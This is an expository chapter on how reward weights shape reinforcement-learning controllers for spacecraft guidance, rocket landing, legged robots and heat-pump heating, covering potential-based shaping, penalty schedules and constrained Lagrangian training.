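Taking the larger of the two relative errors avoids a problem with adding them. Holt, Origer and Izzo (2025) encountered this problem in their work at the European Space Agency, described in *Comparing Behavioural Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Guidance and Control Networks*. When the reward was minus the position error minus the velocity error, training often drove the velocity error to almost zero while the craft was still far from the target. Matching a planet's velocity from a great distance is useless, but it removes one of the two penalties.

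They first divided each error by its tolerance and took the logarithm, so that halving the miss earns the same reward at ten million kilometres as at one million. Each kilometre closer therefore earns more reward as the craft nears the target, whereas under the cart's squared penalty each unit of distance earned less. Training could still settle on matching the target's velocity while far away from it, so they loosened the velocity tolerance in proportion to the position error. Outside the position tolerance, the two logarithms then sum to the logarithm of whichever error is larger relative to its original tolerance. The result resembles Zavoli and Federici's rule.

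Holt and colleagues also found that penalties for propellant use and arrival error pull a policy back and forth during training, because a policy that has not yet learned to reach the target needs more propellant to get there. They therefore expressed arrival error as a velocity change, as they did propellant use. At the end of each training flight, a solver finds a coasting path from the craft to the target. The craft would need one velocity change to enter this path and another to match the target at the end. The reward subtracts both from the return, along with the velocity change already used on the flight.

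The conversion adds an extra penalty for corrections too large for the engine. If the engine could deliver a correction in the time available, the penalty is the velocity change itself. Otherwise, the reward multiplies that velocity change by one plus the natural logarithm of its ratio to the largest change the engine could deliver, so a correction four times too large is penalised at about 2.4 times its velocity change. Without the extra penalty, a policy could leave much of the journey to a hypothetical correction that the engine could not perform.

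Holt and colleagues tested the method on an Earth–Mars flight limited to 348.79 days. They used the same starting mass and engine figures as Zavoli and Federici. The flight ends 577,000 km from Mars, at the edge of the region where the planet's gravity dominates. They compared reinforcement learning with a conventional optimum and with a network that imitates optimal flights. The first two columns below give their results. The other columns, calculated from the engine's exhaust speed and thrust, show what it would take to remove the remaining speed.

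| Trajectory | Mass at the boundary (kg) | Speed relative to Mars (m/s) | Propellant to remove that speed (kg) | Mass afterwards (kg) | Days of full thrust needed | Days left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional optimum | 634.3 | 962 | 30.4 | 603.9 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 611.0 | 380 | 11.7 | 599.3 | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| Imitation | 648.8 | 1,502 | 47.8 | 601.0 | 21.7 | 19.5 |

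At the boundary, the reinforcement-learning policy has used 23.2 kg more propellant than the optimum, but it has also shed more speed. Once every craft has removed its remaining speed, the gap is less than 5 kg. The imitating network has used 14.5 kg less than the optimum at the boundary, but 3 kg more after removing its remaining speed. Mass at the boundary is therefore a poor way to rank these policies. The rocket equation is enough to correct the ranking, because it converts each craft's remaining speed into the propellant needed to remove it.

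A position error is harder to convert into propellant, because the amount needed to correct it depends on the time allowed. Covering 577,000 km in the 3.9 days left to the reinforcement-learning policy would take an average speed of about 1,700 metres per second relative to Mars. Over 30 days, it would take about 220 metres per second. Somebody therefore has to choose how long the correction may last before the error can be converted. Holt and colleagues observed that a single fixed duration could harm learning, and ran a small search over several. They also had to choose the form of the added penalty and a velocity tolerance of 1,000 metres per second.

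Propellant use doesn't show how late the spacecraft would be either. Neither learned policy could remove its remaining speed before the 348.79-day limit, even at full thrust. Whether this matters depends on the mission. Holt and colleagues assume that a different guidance system could take over at the boundary, and that system might have more time.

Robustness may also account for some of the remaining 5 kg. In 200 simulated flights with each of four kinds of error, the reinforcement-learning policy met both tolerances in 87 to 100 per cent of cases, and the imitating network in 0.5 to 7.5 per cent. The reinforcement-learning policy had trained from varied starting points and with random variation in its actions.

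A designer can also remove the arrival error from the reward. In *Reachability-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Impulse Interplanetary Transfers*, Chaudhary, Armellin and Holt (2026) let the policy choose waypoints for most of the flight, then use a solver to compute the last two velocity changes so that the craft reaches Mars with no arrival error. A poor approach therefore results in a larger final manoeuvre. The penalty weights are 25 per kilometre per second of velocity change, 200 per kilometre per second beyond the engine's limit, 10 on an estimate of how far the last leg will exceed that limit, and 500 on each of two ways the calculation can fail, so exceeding the limit by 1 metre per second adds as much penalty as 8 metres per second of ordinary velocity change.

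The policies from three training runs needed an average velocity change of 10.23 kilometres per second, 1.72 per cent more than a conventional solution. When the departure shifted by up to two days, only 6.5 per cent of flights stayed within the engine's limit. In every failure, one of the two final velocity changes exceeded that limit, although the solver still placed the craft at Mars. Training on varied departures brought all flights within the limit, but increased the velocity change on the nominal flight by 0.61 per cent.

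### Five weights for a 95 per cent guarantee

Zavoli and Federici's reward penalised a narrow miss only lightly, however often it happened. A *chance constraint* addresses this by requiring a limit to hold with a stated probability. *Distribution-Agnostic Robust Trajectory Optimization via Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Chaudhary, Armellin and colleagues, 2026) applied such constraints to an Earth–Mars flight with an uncertain starting position and velocity. At least 95 per cent of flights had to arrive within 577,000 km of Mars, and each velocity change had to stay within the engine's limit with the same probability. A third requirement limited the spread of the arrivals.

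A conventional optimiser first computes a trajectory without disturbances, and the learned policy only corrects it. In each training episode, the simulator flies 512 copies of the craft with different starting errors. The reward penalises the 95th percentile of each quantity, the value that only one copy in twenty exceeds. It has five weights:

| Term | Weight | Equivalent in velocity change |
|---|---|---|
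| Velocity change, per km/s | 40 | 1 km/s |
| Velocity change beyond the engine's limit, per km/s | 400 | 10 km/s |
| Miss beyond the 577,000 km radius, per radius | 100 | 2.5 km/s |
| Excess spread at arrival, in normalised units | 50,000,000 | 1.25 km/s for an excess of one millionth |
| Bonus for meeting tight tolerances on all requirements | 180 | 4.5 km/s |

The weight of 50 million is much larger than the others, but it multiplies very small numbers. An excess of one millionth, the tolerance for the bonus, subtracts 50 points from the reward, the same penalty as for 1.25 kilometres per second of velocity change. The whole flight uses about 12 kilometres per second.

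In a test of 100,000 flights, every craft arrived within the radius. The 95th percentile of total velocity change was 12.66 kilometres per second, 5.5 per cent below that of an established conventional method for uncertain flights. The average miss was 147,000 km. The researchers say they expected an offset because the reward contains no term for the average miss. As with the 0.1 per cent tolerance, the reward does not penalise a miss inside the radius. The conventional method's average arrival point lay within about 410 km of the target in each of the two directions reported, while the learned policy's was 108,000 km off in one of them. Some of the reduction in velocity change may come from arriving less accurately, although both methods met the requirements.

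The percentiles make the share of failures count, but the designer still has to decide how heavily to weight it. Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that their method shifts part of the design work to choosing measures, weights and normalisation.

### A landing reward of 2026

An untrained policy almost never lands a rocket, so a reward given only at touchdown gives it very little to learn from, a problem that the Mars flights mostly avoid. Designers of landing controllers therefore add guidance terms that reward progress along the way, as well as a bonus for success and a penalty for crashing.

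Chowdhury and Joshi (2026), in *Curriculum-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Autonomous Rocket Landing under Atmospheric Uncertainty*, trained a simulated rocket to fly to a pad 1,000 to 1,500 distance units away and land in wind, turbulence and gusts. The pad has a radius of 16 units. Twenty times a second, the policy switches the engine on or off and chooses how to tilt. These are the main terms of the reward for the full task, before a common factor of 0.1:

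| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Getting closer to the pad | +0.08 per unit |
| Engine thrust towards the pad when the rocket is slow | up to +0.45 per decision |
| Engine thrust against the motion when the rocket is too fast | up to +0.90 per decision |
| Exceeding the safe horizontal speed | up to −1.2 per decision |
| Exceeding the safe descent speed | up to −0.8 per decision |
| Time | −0.015 per decision |
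| Engine on | −0.002 per decision |
| Successful landing within 10° of upright | +40 to +55 |
| Crash | −15 to −51 |
| Leaving the simulated area | −30 |

The safe speeds come from the formula for stopping distance. A rocket that brakes steadily at rate $a$ can stop within distance $d$ if its speed is at most $\sqrt{2ad}$, so the allowed speed falls as the rocket nears the pad.

The penalty for using fuel is very small. The engine burns 0.6 units of fuel per decision, and the tank holds 1,000, so burning a full tank loses about 3.3 points, the same amount the rocket earns by getting 42 units closer to the pad. The time penalty for one decision equals the fuel penalty for 7.5 decisions of thrust, so the reward favours a fast flight over a fuel-efficient one wherever the two conflict. Well-aimed thrust also earns points. A stationary rocket 1,000 units away that tilts by 30 degrees and fires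 towards the pad gains about 0.2 points per decision, more than ten times the combined fuel and time penalties.

The trained policy landed in 96.7 per cent of 100,000 attempts, ranging from 98.8 per cent in calm conditions to 88.1 per cent in the worst weather. Chowdhury and Joshi (2026) reported in *Curriculum-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Far-Range Rocket Landing* that a version without weather achieved 99.98 per cent success with 69 per cent of the fuel left. Burning fuel reduced the reward by at most about one point, while progress towards the pad added about 90. The fuel weight can hardly explain why so much fuel was left, and the time penalty and the physics of the flight are likelier causes.

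The same paper reports 68.3 per cent success for an earlier controller, whose reward could reach hundreds of points per step. Chowdhury and Joshi argue that such large rewards hindered learning, and say they reduced the number of hand-tuned constants from fifteen to eight. But their table lists thirteen weights for the landing stages, two of which are zero in the full task. The two controllers also differ in their inputs and training stages, so the comparison cannot show how much the new reward contributed.

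### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Some guidance terms can speed up learning without changing which policy is best. The method is *potential-based shaping*. The designer picks a function Φ, the potential, that gives every state a number, for instance a higher one the closer the rocket is to the pad. At each step from state $s_t$ to state $s_{t+1}$, the reward gains the extra term

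$$\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t),$$

where γ is the discount factor. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted extra terms add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0),$$

because each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. It depends on where the episode started and not on what the policy did, so every policy's return from that start shifts by the same amount and their order stays the same.

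Chowdhury and Joshi's progress reward resembles this, with a potential of −0.08 times the distance to the pad. But as they point out, it does not have the exact form that guarantees an unchanged best policy. The first of two differences is that the potential does not return to zero at the end. Without discounting, the progress rewards add up to 0.08 × (starting distance − final distance). The starting distance is fixed, so the term, though spread over the episode, has the same effect on the best policy as a terminal error penalty of 0.08 per unit of distance.

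The second difference is that the term omits the discount factor. Suppose the rocket moves 100 units closer at the start and retreats by the same distance 100 decisions later. It gains 8 points and then loses 8, but at the paper's discount factor of 0.995 the later loss counts as only 4.8, so the rocket has a net gain of about 3. Under exact potential-based shaping, this movement would add no more reward than waiting at the starting point for the same time.

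A reward for every step in a desirable place can change the best policy much more. In the first training stage, the rocket learns to hover above the pad. It receives 0.3 points for each decision inside the hover region, and 30 points when it has stayed there for 15 decisions in a row, which also ends the episode. A rocket that repeatedly left after 14 decisions and returned two decisions later could keep collecting the smaller reward. After the time penalty, this would average about 0.24 points per decision, or about 47 points in total at a discount factor of 0.995. Unless a time limit cuts the episode short, that is more than the 30-point bonus for finishing. A potential-based reward would add points when the rocket entered the region and subtract them when it left, so repeated visits would bring no net gain.

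The landing bonus and crash penalty also change the best policy, in this case deliberately. A landing within 10 degrees of upright earns at least 40 points and a crash loses at least 15, so the outcomes differ by at least 55 points. Ignoring discounting, raising the success rate by one percentage point therefore adds at least 0.55 points to the expected reward, enough to justify burning about a sixth of a tank. Zavoli and Federici's reward has no such jump at the edge of its tolerance, which is why a narrow miss lowers it so little.

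Designers can avoid most guidance terms by giving the policy a good trajectory to start from. Chaudhary and colleagues also applied their chance-constrained method to a rocket landing, in which a conventional optimiser computes the descent and the policy learns to correct it. The reward penalises propellant use, exceeding the thrust limit, straying from the approach corridor, and errors and spread at touchdown. It also includes a bonus of 200, but no term for getting closer to the pad. The rocket used 4,922 kg of propellant on average, 28 kg more than the optimum without disturbances. Even with random disturbances absent from training, its touchdown points had a standard deviation of less than a metre in each direction.

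## A walking robot charged for motor power

A walking robot usually has to follow a velocity that an operator commands rather than reach a final target, so its error is a tracking error. Energy matters because the robot carries its own battery and its motors can overheat. In *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Aractingi, Léziart and colleagues trained policies for a small open-source robot with four legs and twelve motors. They repeated the training with eight different weights on motor power.

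### The reward and the power model

A hundred times a second, the policy reads the robot's orientation, velocities, joint angles and recent actions, together with the command, and sets a target angle for each joint. A simple controller converts the gap between the target and actual angles into motor torque. The command $V^{cmd}$ specifies forward, sideways and turning speeds, and the reward for matching it with the actual velocity $V$ is

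$$r_{vel} = 6\,e^{-\lVert V^{cmd}-V\rVert^2}.$$

A perfect match earns 6 points. Near the commanded velocity, the reward falls roughly with the square of the error, as with the cart's squared miss. A mismatch of 0.1 m/s reduces the reward by 1 per cent, and one of 0.3 m/s reduces it by about 9 per cent.

The reward then subtracts weighted penalties for low foot swings, slipping feet, a tilting or bouncing body, joints far from their resting angles, jerky joint commands and power lost in the motors. For a joint turning at speed ω with output torque τ, the power loss in watts is

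$$P = \tau_f\,\omega + \frac{(\tau+\tau_f)^2}{4.81}, \qquad \tau_f = 0.0477\,\text{sign}(\omega) + 0.000135\,\omega.$$

The first term is friction and the second is heat in the motor coils. A joint that holds a torque of 1 newton-metre without moving wastes 0.21 W, and at 2 newton-metres it wastes 0.83 W. If the joint turns at 10 radians per second while applying 1 newton-metre, friction raises the total loss to 0.72 W. Because the heat grows with the square of the torque, a robot can save power by standing on straighter legs, which need less torque to support the body.

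The published weights cannot be used to work out how much tracking reward offsets a watt of power loss, so the measured results are a better guide to the trade-off. With the default power weight of 2, a robot losing 12 W would incur a penalty of 24 points per step, four times the maximum tracking reward. Solo12 still learned to walk, so the training code presumably scales the power down before applying the weight.

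### What each watt saved did to the tracking

Aractingi and colleagues tested each policy in simulation for five seconds at a commanded forward speed of 1.5 m/s, the fastest in training. The last column below shows the increase in error since the previous row divided by the power saved.

| Power weight | Power (W) | Velocity error (m/s) | Added error per watt saved (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.7 | 0.079 | – |
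| 1 | 13.7 | 0.092 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 10.2 | 0.145 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 0.198 | 0.021 |
| 20 | 5.5 | 0.275 | 0.035 |

The first 4 watts saved add 0.013 m/s of error, while the last 2.2 watts add 0.077 m/s, so each watt saved adds about eleven times as much error at the end of the sweep as at the beginning. Aractingi and colleagues favour weights of 3 to 4, and a weight of 4 saves 42 per cent of the power used at weight 0.

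Most of the power saving comes from a change in gait rather than a lower speed. Even if the error consisted entirely of lost forward speed, the robot would be only 14 per cent slower at weight 20 than at weight 0, but it uses 69 per cent less power.

The overall trend is more reliable than the individual slopes, because the reported spread of the velocity errors, between 0.05 and 0.16 m/s, is larger than most differences between neighbouring rows. Raising the weight from 3 to 4 adds just 0.005 m/s of error per watt saved, which breaks the pattern.

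According to the text, the reward is also ill-defined above a weight of 10 and training fails, yet the table lists a policy at a weight of 20 that misses the commanded speed by less than a fifth. Perhaps only some of the runs at that weight failed, but the paper does not explain the difference. The table's percentage errors also fit a commanded speed of 1 m/s, not 1.5 m/s.

### Standing still as a training trap

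Early in training, a policy moves the joints almost at random. Standing still tends to give a higher return than this, because the motors waste little power, the feet do not slip and the body stays level. A first attempt at a step adds penalties immediately, often ends in a fall and brings the robot barely closer to the commanded velocity. The learning algorithm improves the policy through small adjustments, and those that move it away from standing can lower the return, even if a fluent gait would have a much higher one. The policy is then stuck at a *local optimum*, which is better than everything close to it but not the best overall.

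Solo12's velocity reward adds to the incentive to stand still. A motionless robot earns 78 per cent of the full tracking reward at a forward command of 0.5 m/s, but only 11 per cent at 1.5 m/s. The average over the full range of training commands is about 32 per cent.

Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots*, met the same problem with ANYmal, a robot weighing about 32 kg. With low penalties on joint torque and speed, the robot moved unnaturally, and with high ones it stood still. They multiplied every penalty, except the one for missing the objective itself, by a factor that rises during training. The factor starts at 0.3, and each training iteration raises it to the power 0.997, so it reaches about 0.41 after 100 iterations and 0.94 after 1,000. The robot first learns to walk crudely, and the growing penalties then refine its gait.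 By the end of training, the penalties have almost their full weight.

Aractingi and colleagues multiplied the penalties by a factor that rose steadily from 0 to 1, and compared this with applying full penalties from the start, with three runs of each. The runs with full penalties from the start ended with a lower average reward. They incurred small penalties but followed the commanded velocity poorly. Since the final weights were the same in both cases, these runs had missed a policy with a higher return. A better training schedule can fix this kind of failure without changing the final weights.

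Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, tested the idea on four simulated tasks for robot arms. Their reward weights the task by $1-w$ and penalties for effort, jerk and abrupt commands by $w$. At $w = 0.25$, training on the full reward from the start succeeded in 62.1 per cent of attempts. Training on the task alone first, and adding the penalties once progress levelled off, raised success to 97.6 per cent. It also raised the average reward under the final weights from 0.282 to 0.349, so the runs trained on the full reward from the start had been stuck on worse solutions.

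At $w = 0.75$, where the penalties count nine times as much relative to the task, both methods almost never succeeded. The two-stage method first trained on the task alone, but its success rate still collapsed once the penalties were added. This suggests that neglecting the task had become the better policy under those weights, a possibility discussed in the heating case. If so, changing the training schedule could not fix the problem.

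Designers also have to decide how abruptly to add the penalties. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that sudden changes in the reward can disrupt the network's predictions of return and encourage the policy to exploit loopholes. Freitag and colleagues found that spreading the change over 200,000 steps was only slightly better than making it at once, and that giving the policy enough time to learn the task beforehand mattered more.

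### An electric car that adds the energy term last

In *Closing the Regenerative-Energy Gap in Learned Path Following*, Sabaa and Emam (2026) used a five-phase schedule to train a simulated electric car that recovers energy when it brakes. The car first learns to control its speed on a straight road, then to follow a curved path, and then to recover from disturbances. The energy weight is zero until the last phase, when it becomes 0.3.

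With the full schedule, the car used 26.9 kilojoules on the test path. Three shorter schedules, each with the same total number of training steps, produced cars that used between 47.5 and 63.7 kilojoules. The full schedule gave the largest sideways error, 0.379 metres compared with 0.312 to 0.332 for the shorter schedules, as one would expect from a controller also trained to save energy.

Sabaa and Emam attribute the saving largely to timing, arguing that an early energy term would compete with learning to follow the path. Their experiment cannot show this, because it only compares training with an energy term to training without one. The shorter schedules all omit the last phase, so their energy weight stays at zero throughout. Testing the timing would require training another car with an energy weight of 0.3 from the first step.

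### A rig that tracked worse without an energy penalty

Training can also fall short when the energy weight is too low. Schäfer, Seliger and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient Industrial Control*, trained controllers for the Quanser Aero 2, a laboratory rig with two rotors that tilt a beam to a commanded angle. The reward at each step is

$$R = -(1-\alpha)\,|\text{angle error}| - \alpha\,(\text{electrical power}),$$

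with both quantities normalised. They ran a weight sweep with α at 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, training five controllers at each value.

Performance changed sharply as the energy weight α rose from 0 to 0.25. Part of this change is expected, because raising α from 0.05 to 0.25 makes power more than six times as important relative to error. But the controllers with low energy weights were also worse overall, as other weights gave better combinations of power and tracking. On the real rig, controllers trained with α up to 0.25 overshot the target and kept oscillating, while those trained with higher values moved more smoothly.

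The best policy's error never grows as error gains weight relative to energy, so training at low α must have failed to find the best policy. Schäfer and colleagues suspect that Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the network's parameters and rescales each adjustment according to recent ones, may bias training towards controllers that switch abruptly between extreme voltages. In preliminary experiments, the effect was weaker with a simpler algorithm that does not rescale its adjustments. This remains a hypothesis, and the power penalty may also help just by discouraging violent inputs. A designer who sees poor tracking in such a case might lower the energy weight further, which would make the tracking worse.

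### Stand-ins for energy

Many robot rewards penalise torque, joint speed or joint acceleration instead of energy use, since these quantities are easy to read from a simulator and tend to rise with energy use. For three commercial four-legged robots, for example, *Bridging the Gap* (2026) weights squared torque at 0.0002 and following the commanded forward and sideways velocity at 1.5.

Aractingi and colleagues also trained Solo12 with penalties on torque, joint speed and joint acceleration in place of the power term:

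| Penalty | Power (W) | Velocity error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Torque, speed and acceleration | 15.5 | 0.122 |
| Power, weight 2 | 12.0 | 0.121 |
| Power, weight 1 | 13.7 | 0.092 |

The controller trained with the stand-ins uses 29 per cent more power than the one trained with a power penalty weighted at 2, at almost the same velocity error. With a weight of 1, the power penalty gives both lower power use and lower velocity error than the stand-ins. This is probably because the stand-ins also discourage movements that waste little power, such as a quick swing of an unloaded leg. Aractingi and colleagues point out that three weights in different units are also harder to tune than one. Their table gives results for only one set of these three weights, so a better set might narrow the gap.

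A stand-in for energy use can even penalise behaviour that saves energy. Sabaa and Emam compared a penalty on the size of the car's acceleration, which treats braking and speeding up alike, with their energy term, which credits the car for power recovered in braking. When the car could see the road ahead, replacing the acceleration penalty with the energy term raised the share of driving energy recovered from 23.1 to 47.9 per cent, and the sideways error barely changed, from 0.310 to 0.314 metres. These figures come from one training run per version.

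When a robot's motors overheat before its battery runs out, total energy use is only a stand-in for motor temperature, which is the actual limit. The Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot, shuts down when any one motor reaches about 86 °C, even if the other eleven are cool. Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026), in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, therefore wanted to penalise the heat of the hottest motors. But temperature changes too slowly to penalise directly. An extra 10 W of heat would eventually warm a motor by about twenty degrees, but it adds only half a degree in 20 seconds, which is about as long as a training episode can usefully cover. Their reward instead uses a thermal model to predict the temperature each motor would settle at if the robot kept walking the same way.

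The researchers switched this penalty on at full weight after 5,000 training iterations, once the robot could cross difficult ground. The table gives the predicted temperature of the hottest motor in simulation as the robot carries a 5 kg load at 1 m/s.

| Training reward | Hottest motor (°C) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 131 |
| Ordinary reward plus squared-torque penalty | 80 |
| Heat penalty, weight 0.2 | 72 |
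| Heat penalty, weight 0.3 | 67 |

The squared-torque penalty had the largest weight at which the robot still learned to walk on all the training terrain. It did at least as well as a heat penalty with a weight of 0.1, so penalising a better-chosen quantity does not help if the weight is too low. Ségas and colleagues settled on a heat-penalty weight of 0.2 because 0.3 harmed tracking on more kinds of terrain, although 0.2 still increased the velocity error on stairs by 18 to 19 per cent.

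On a real robot with the same load, the ordinary policy overheated after 19 minutes. The policy with the heat penalty walked for 174 minutes, until the battery was empty, and drew 142 W, compared with 244 W for the ordinary policy. Each figure comes from a single run, and neither run used the squared-torque penalty, so the hardware test does not show how much the thermal model improves on a simple torque penalty.

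### A weight sweep from 2026

In *LoComposition*, Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026) ran a sweep on the Go2 with far fewer reward terms than were used for Solo12. Their reward contains only velocity tracking and a penalty on the joints' mechanical power. A robot that exceeds separate limits on torque, joint speed or body tilt can earn less reward afterwards. The power weight rises steadily over the first 12,000 training iterations and then stays constant.

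The main comparison is between final reward weights of 0 and 0.008, with twelve training runs for each. *Cost of transport* is the energy used divided by the robot's weight times the distance covered. The terrain level measures how far the robot progressed through increasingly difficult ground in training.

| Final power weight | Cost of transport | Velocity error (m/s) | Terrain level |
|---|---|---|---|
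| 0 | 1.18 | 0.17 | 3.72 |
| 0.008 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 3.11 |

The penalty cuts energy use per metre by 76 per cent and barely affects velocity tracking. Most of the loss in performance is in the robot's ability to cross rough ground, which velocity error alone would not reveal. Across the sweep, higher weights lowered the cost of transport and gradually reduced the terrain level, but training never failed completely.

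On the real robot, the policy with the power penalty completed a course with 10 and 20 cm platforms and a descending ramp in four of five attempts, while the policy without the penalty failed all five. The unpenalised robot had learned a bounding gait that kept all four feet off the ground for about a quarter of the time, which left little margin for delays. When Kordos and colleagues added a 20-millisecond delay in simulation, the unpenalised robot's velocity error rose from 0.17 to 0.47 m/s, while the penalised robot's rose from 0.19 to 0.26 m/s. The sweep in simulation had therefore made the power penalty look more harmful to walking on rough ground than it was on this course.

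A weight that works on one robot may fail on another. Kordos and colleagues adjusted the power weight for body mass when they trained two larger robots in simulation, and obtained costs of transport of 0.29 and 0.33. *Energy-Efficient Gait Adaptation via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) reports that, with a different energy reward, the small Go1 robot walked stably at energy weights of up to 1.0, but the larger AlienGo sank into a crouch at 0.5, with too little joint torque to hold itself up.

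## A heat pump that must save electricity and keep a house warm

Designers of learned heating and cooling controllers usually choose reward weights by trial and error. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) reports that Togashi's 2025 review of 79 studies found 68 reward structures with weights chosen this way. *PIRS* (2026) cites the same review as finding that most of these rewards suit one problem and rarely transfer to other building types or climates. Most papers also report results for only one weight, so readers cannot tell how the controller would behave at others. Liebeskind and colleagues therefore trained controllers for one house at twelve weights, then replaced the weight with a constraint.

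### The house and its reward

The house is a simulated 192-square-metre home in Brussels. A family of five is home before 7 am and after 8 pm on weekdays, and all day at weekends. An electric heat pump warms the house through the floor, and there is no cooling. Every 15 minutes, the controller sets how hard the heat pump's compressor works.

The comfort bounds are centred on 22.5 °C. The allowed deviation varies randomly between episodes, from 0.5 to 3 degrees while the family is at home and from 3 to 10 degrees while they are out. The daily times for switching between these bounds also shift by up to an hour in each episode. The controller receives the current bounds and a forecast of later ones, so it can start heating before the family comes home.

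Liebeskind and colleagues measure discomfort in kelvin-hours, the same unit as the degree-hours used earlier. An hour spent one degree outside the bounds adds one kelvin-hour, and so do two hours spent half a degree outside. With energy use expressed for the whole house, the reward at each step is

reward = −(electrical power ÷ 4 kW) − w × (degrees outside the bounds),

where $w$ is the weight on discomfort. The exchange rate is therefore $4w$ kilowatt-hours per kelvin-hour. The twelve weights run from 0.02 to 2, each about one and a half times the one before, so the exchange rate runs from 0.08 to 8 kWh per kelvin-hour. Sinergym's default rate of 10 kWh would correspond to a weight of 2.5 in this house.

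The researchers used three methods at every weight:

- *Soft actor-critic*, or SAC, trains a policy that picks its actions partly at random, and adds a bonus to the reward for keeping them varied.
- *Deep deterministic policy gradient*, or DDPG, trains a policy that gives one definite action for each situation, and adds noise to that action during training so that the policy tries alternatives.
- *Model predictive control*, or MPC, involves no reinforcement learning. At each step it uses a model of the house to plan the next 24 hours, carries out the first 15 minutes of the plan and then plans again.

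For both learning algorithms, the researchers searched for good training settings separately at each weight, then trained five controllers with those settings. The results below are averages over three 14-day test periods, all outside the summer.

### Where the discomfort weight has an effect

At the lowest weights, the best policy is to leave the heat pump off. Discomfort then reaches 2,390 kelvin-hours in a fortnight, which means the house is on average about 7 degrees outside its bounds. Heating it properly takes about 415 kWh and removes nearly all of this discomfort, using 0.17 kWh per kelvin-hour removed. At a weight of 0.02, heating is worthwhile only if it uses less than 0.08 kWh per kelvin-hour, so full heating is not. Full heating becomes better than no heating at a weight of about 0.044. A controller that leaves the house cold at the lowest weights has found the best policy, so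 better training would not change its behaviour, unlike that of a robot that gets stuck standing still.

The MPC left the heat pump off even at a weight of 0.07. At that weight, a fortnight without heating has a total penalty equivalent to 671 kWh, while heating the house as the MPC does at a weight of 2 would have reduced the penalty to about 417 kWh. Liebeskind and colleagues point out that the MPC plans only 24 hours ahead and assigns no value to the state of the house after that. The plan therefore leaves out part of the benefit of storing heat in the floor, which also reduces discomfort the next day. The two learning algorithms began heating at lower weights than the MPC did.

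Energy use changes most when the weight is between about 0.05 and 0.4. Within this range, each increase in weight takes between 0.08 and 0.6 kWh for each kelvin-hour avoided. At a weight of 0.375, all three methods use more than 90 per cent of the electricity they use at a weight of 2.

Above 0.4, raising the discomfort weight has much less effect on energy use. Going from 0.375 to 2 increases energy use by 3 per cent for the MPC and by 5 and 9 per cent for the two learning algorithms. Discomfort falls by a factor of 2.2 for the MPC and about seven for the learning algorithms. But little discomfort remains at 0.375, and each kelvin-hour avoided takes up to 6.5 kWh. Much of the remaining discomfort probably occurs when the temperature bounds tighten before the family comes home. Floor heating responds slowly, so preventing this discomfort requires the heat pump to start hours earlier and keep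 an empty house warm.

Readers therefore can't infer much from a published weight unless they know where it lies relative to this range. Doubling the weight from 0.05 to 0.1 can determine whether the house is heated at all, while doubling it from 1 to 2 barely affects the bill. The range also differs between algorithms. Especially below about 0.16, the same weight can lead to very different energy use with different algorithms, so a designer who changes the algorithm may have to choose the weight again.

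Earlier experiments showed similarly diminishing returns. For *A Comparison of Classical and Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for HVAC Control*, Wang, Willes and colleagues (2023) trained controllers for a simulated warehouse in Arizona. They used Sinergym's reward, in which the energy and comfort weights sum to 1.

| Energy weight | Energy use (kWh) | Time outside 18–27 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 25,447 | 15.89% |
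| 0.5 | 25,639 | 10.85% |
| 0.25 | 26,222 | 8.99% |

The exchange rate triples from each row to the next. The first tripling raises electricity use by 38 kWh for each percentage point of time brought back into range, and the second raises it by 313 kWh. A controller with fixed temperature settings used 28,429 kWh and was outside the range only 4.64 per cent of the time, so these three weights covered only part of the possible trade-off.

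*An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control* (Manjavacas, Campoy-Nieves and colleagues, 2024) tested comfort weights of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 in an office and a data centre. Comfort improved most between 0.25 and 0.5. In two cases, a weight of 1 gave slightly worse comfort than 0.75, even though it removed energy from the reward. Additional runs at 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99 gave nearly the same result, and the researchers concluded that the controllers had reached a physical limit on comfort.

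### Replacing the weight with a constraint

A weighted sum is an odd way to express a requirement, because the controller may accept any amount of discomfort if the energy saving is large enough. *ADAPT* (2026) describes strict temperature control in data centres as critical for equipment reliability, but its reward adds a weighted temperature penalty to a weighted energy penalty.

In a *constrained decision problem*, usually called a constrained Markov decision process, the reward contains only energy use, and a separate running total tracks discomfort. The designer sets a limit $d$ on expected discomfort, and training searches for the policy that uses the least energy within that limit.

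*Lagrangian training* turns this problem back into a series of weighted sums. The weight on discomfort becomes a Lagrange multiplier, λ, and the algorithm adjusts it as follows:

1. Train the policy for a while on the reward −(energy) − λ × (discomfort), as if λ were an ordinary weight.
2. Estimate the policy's expected discomfort, $\hat J$. Liebeskind and colleagues train a second prediction network for this.
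3. Change the multiplier in proportion to the amount by which discomfort exceeds the budget:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta\,(\hat J - d),$$

where η is a small step size. If the result is below zero or above a chosen cap, set λ to that limit.

4. Return to step 1.

The multiplier rises while discomfort is over budget and falls while it is under. If the multiplier settles between zero and the cap, discomfort equals the budget. The designer sets the discomfort budget, and the algorithm finds the weight that meets it.

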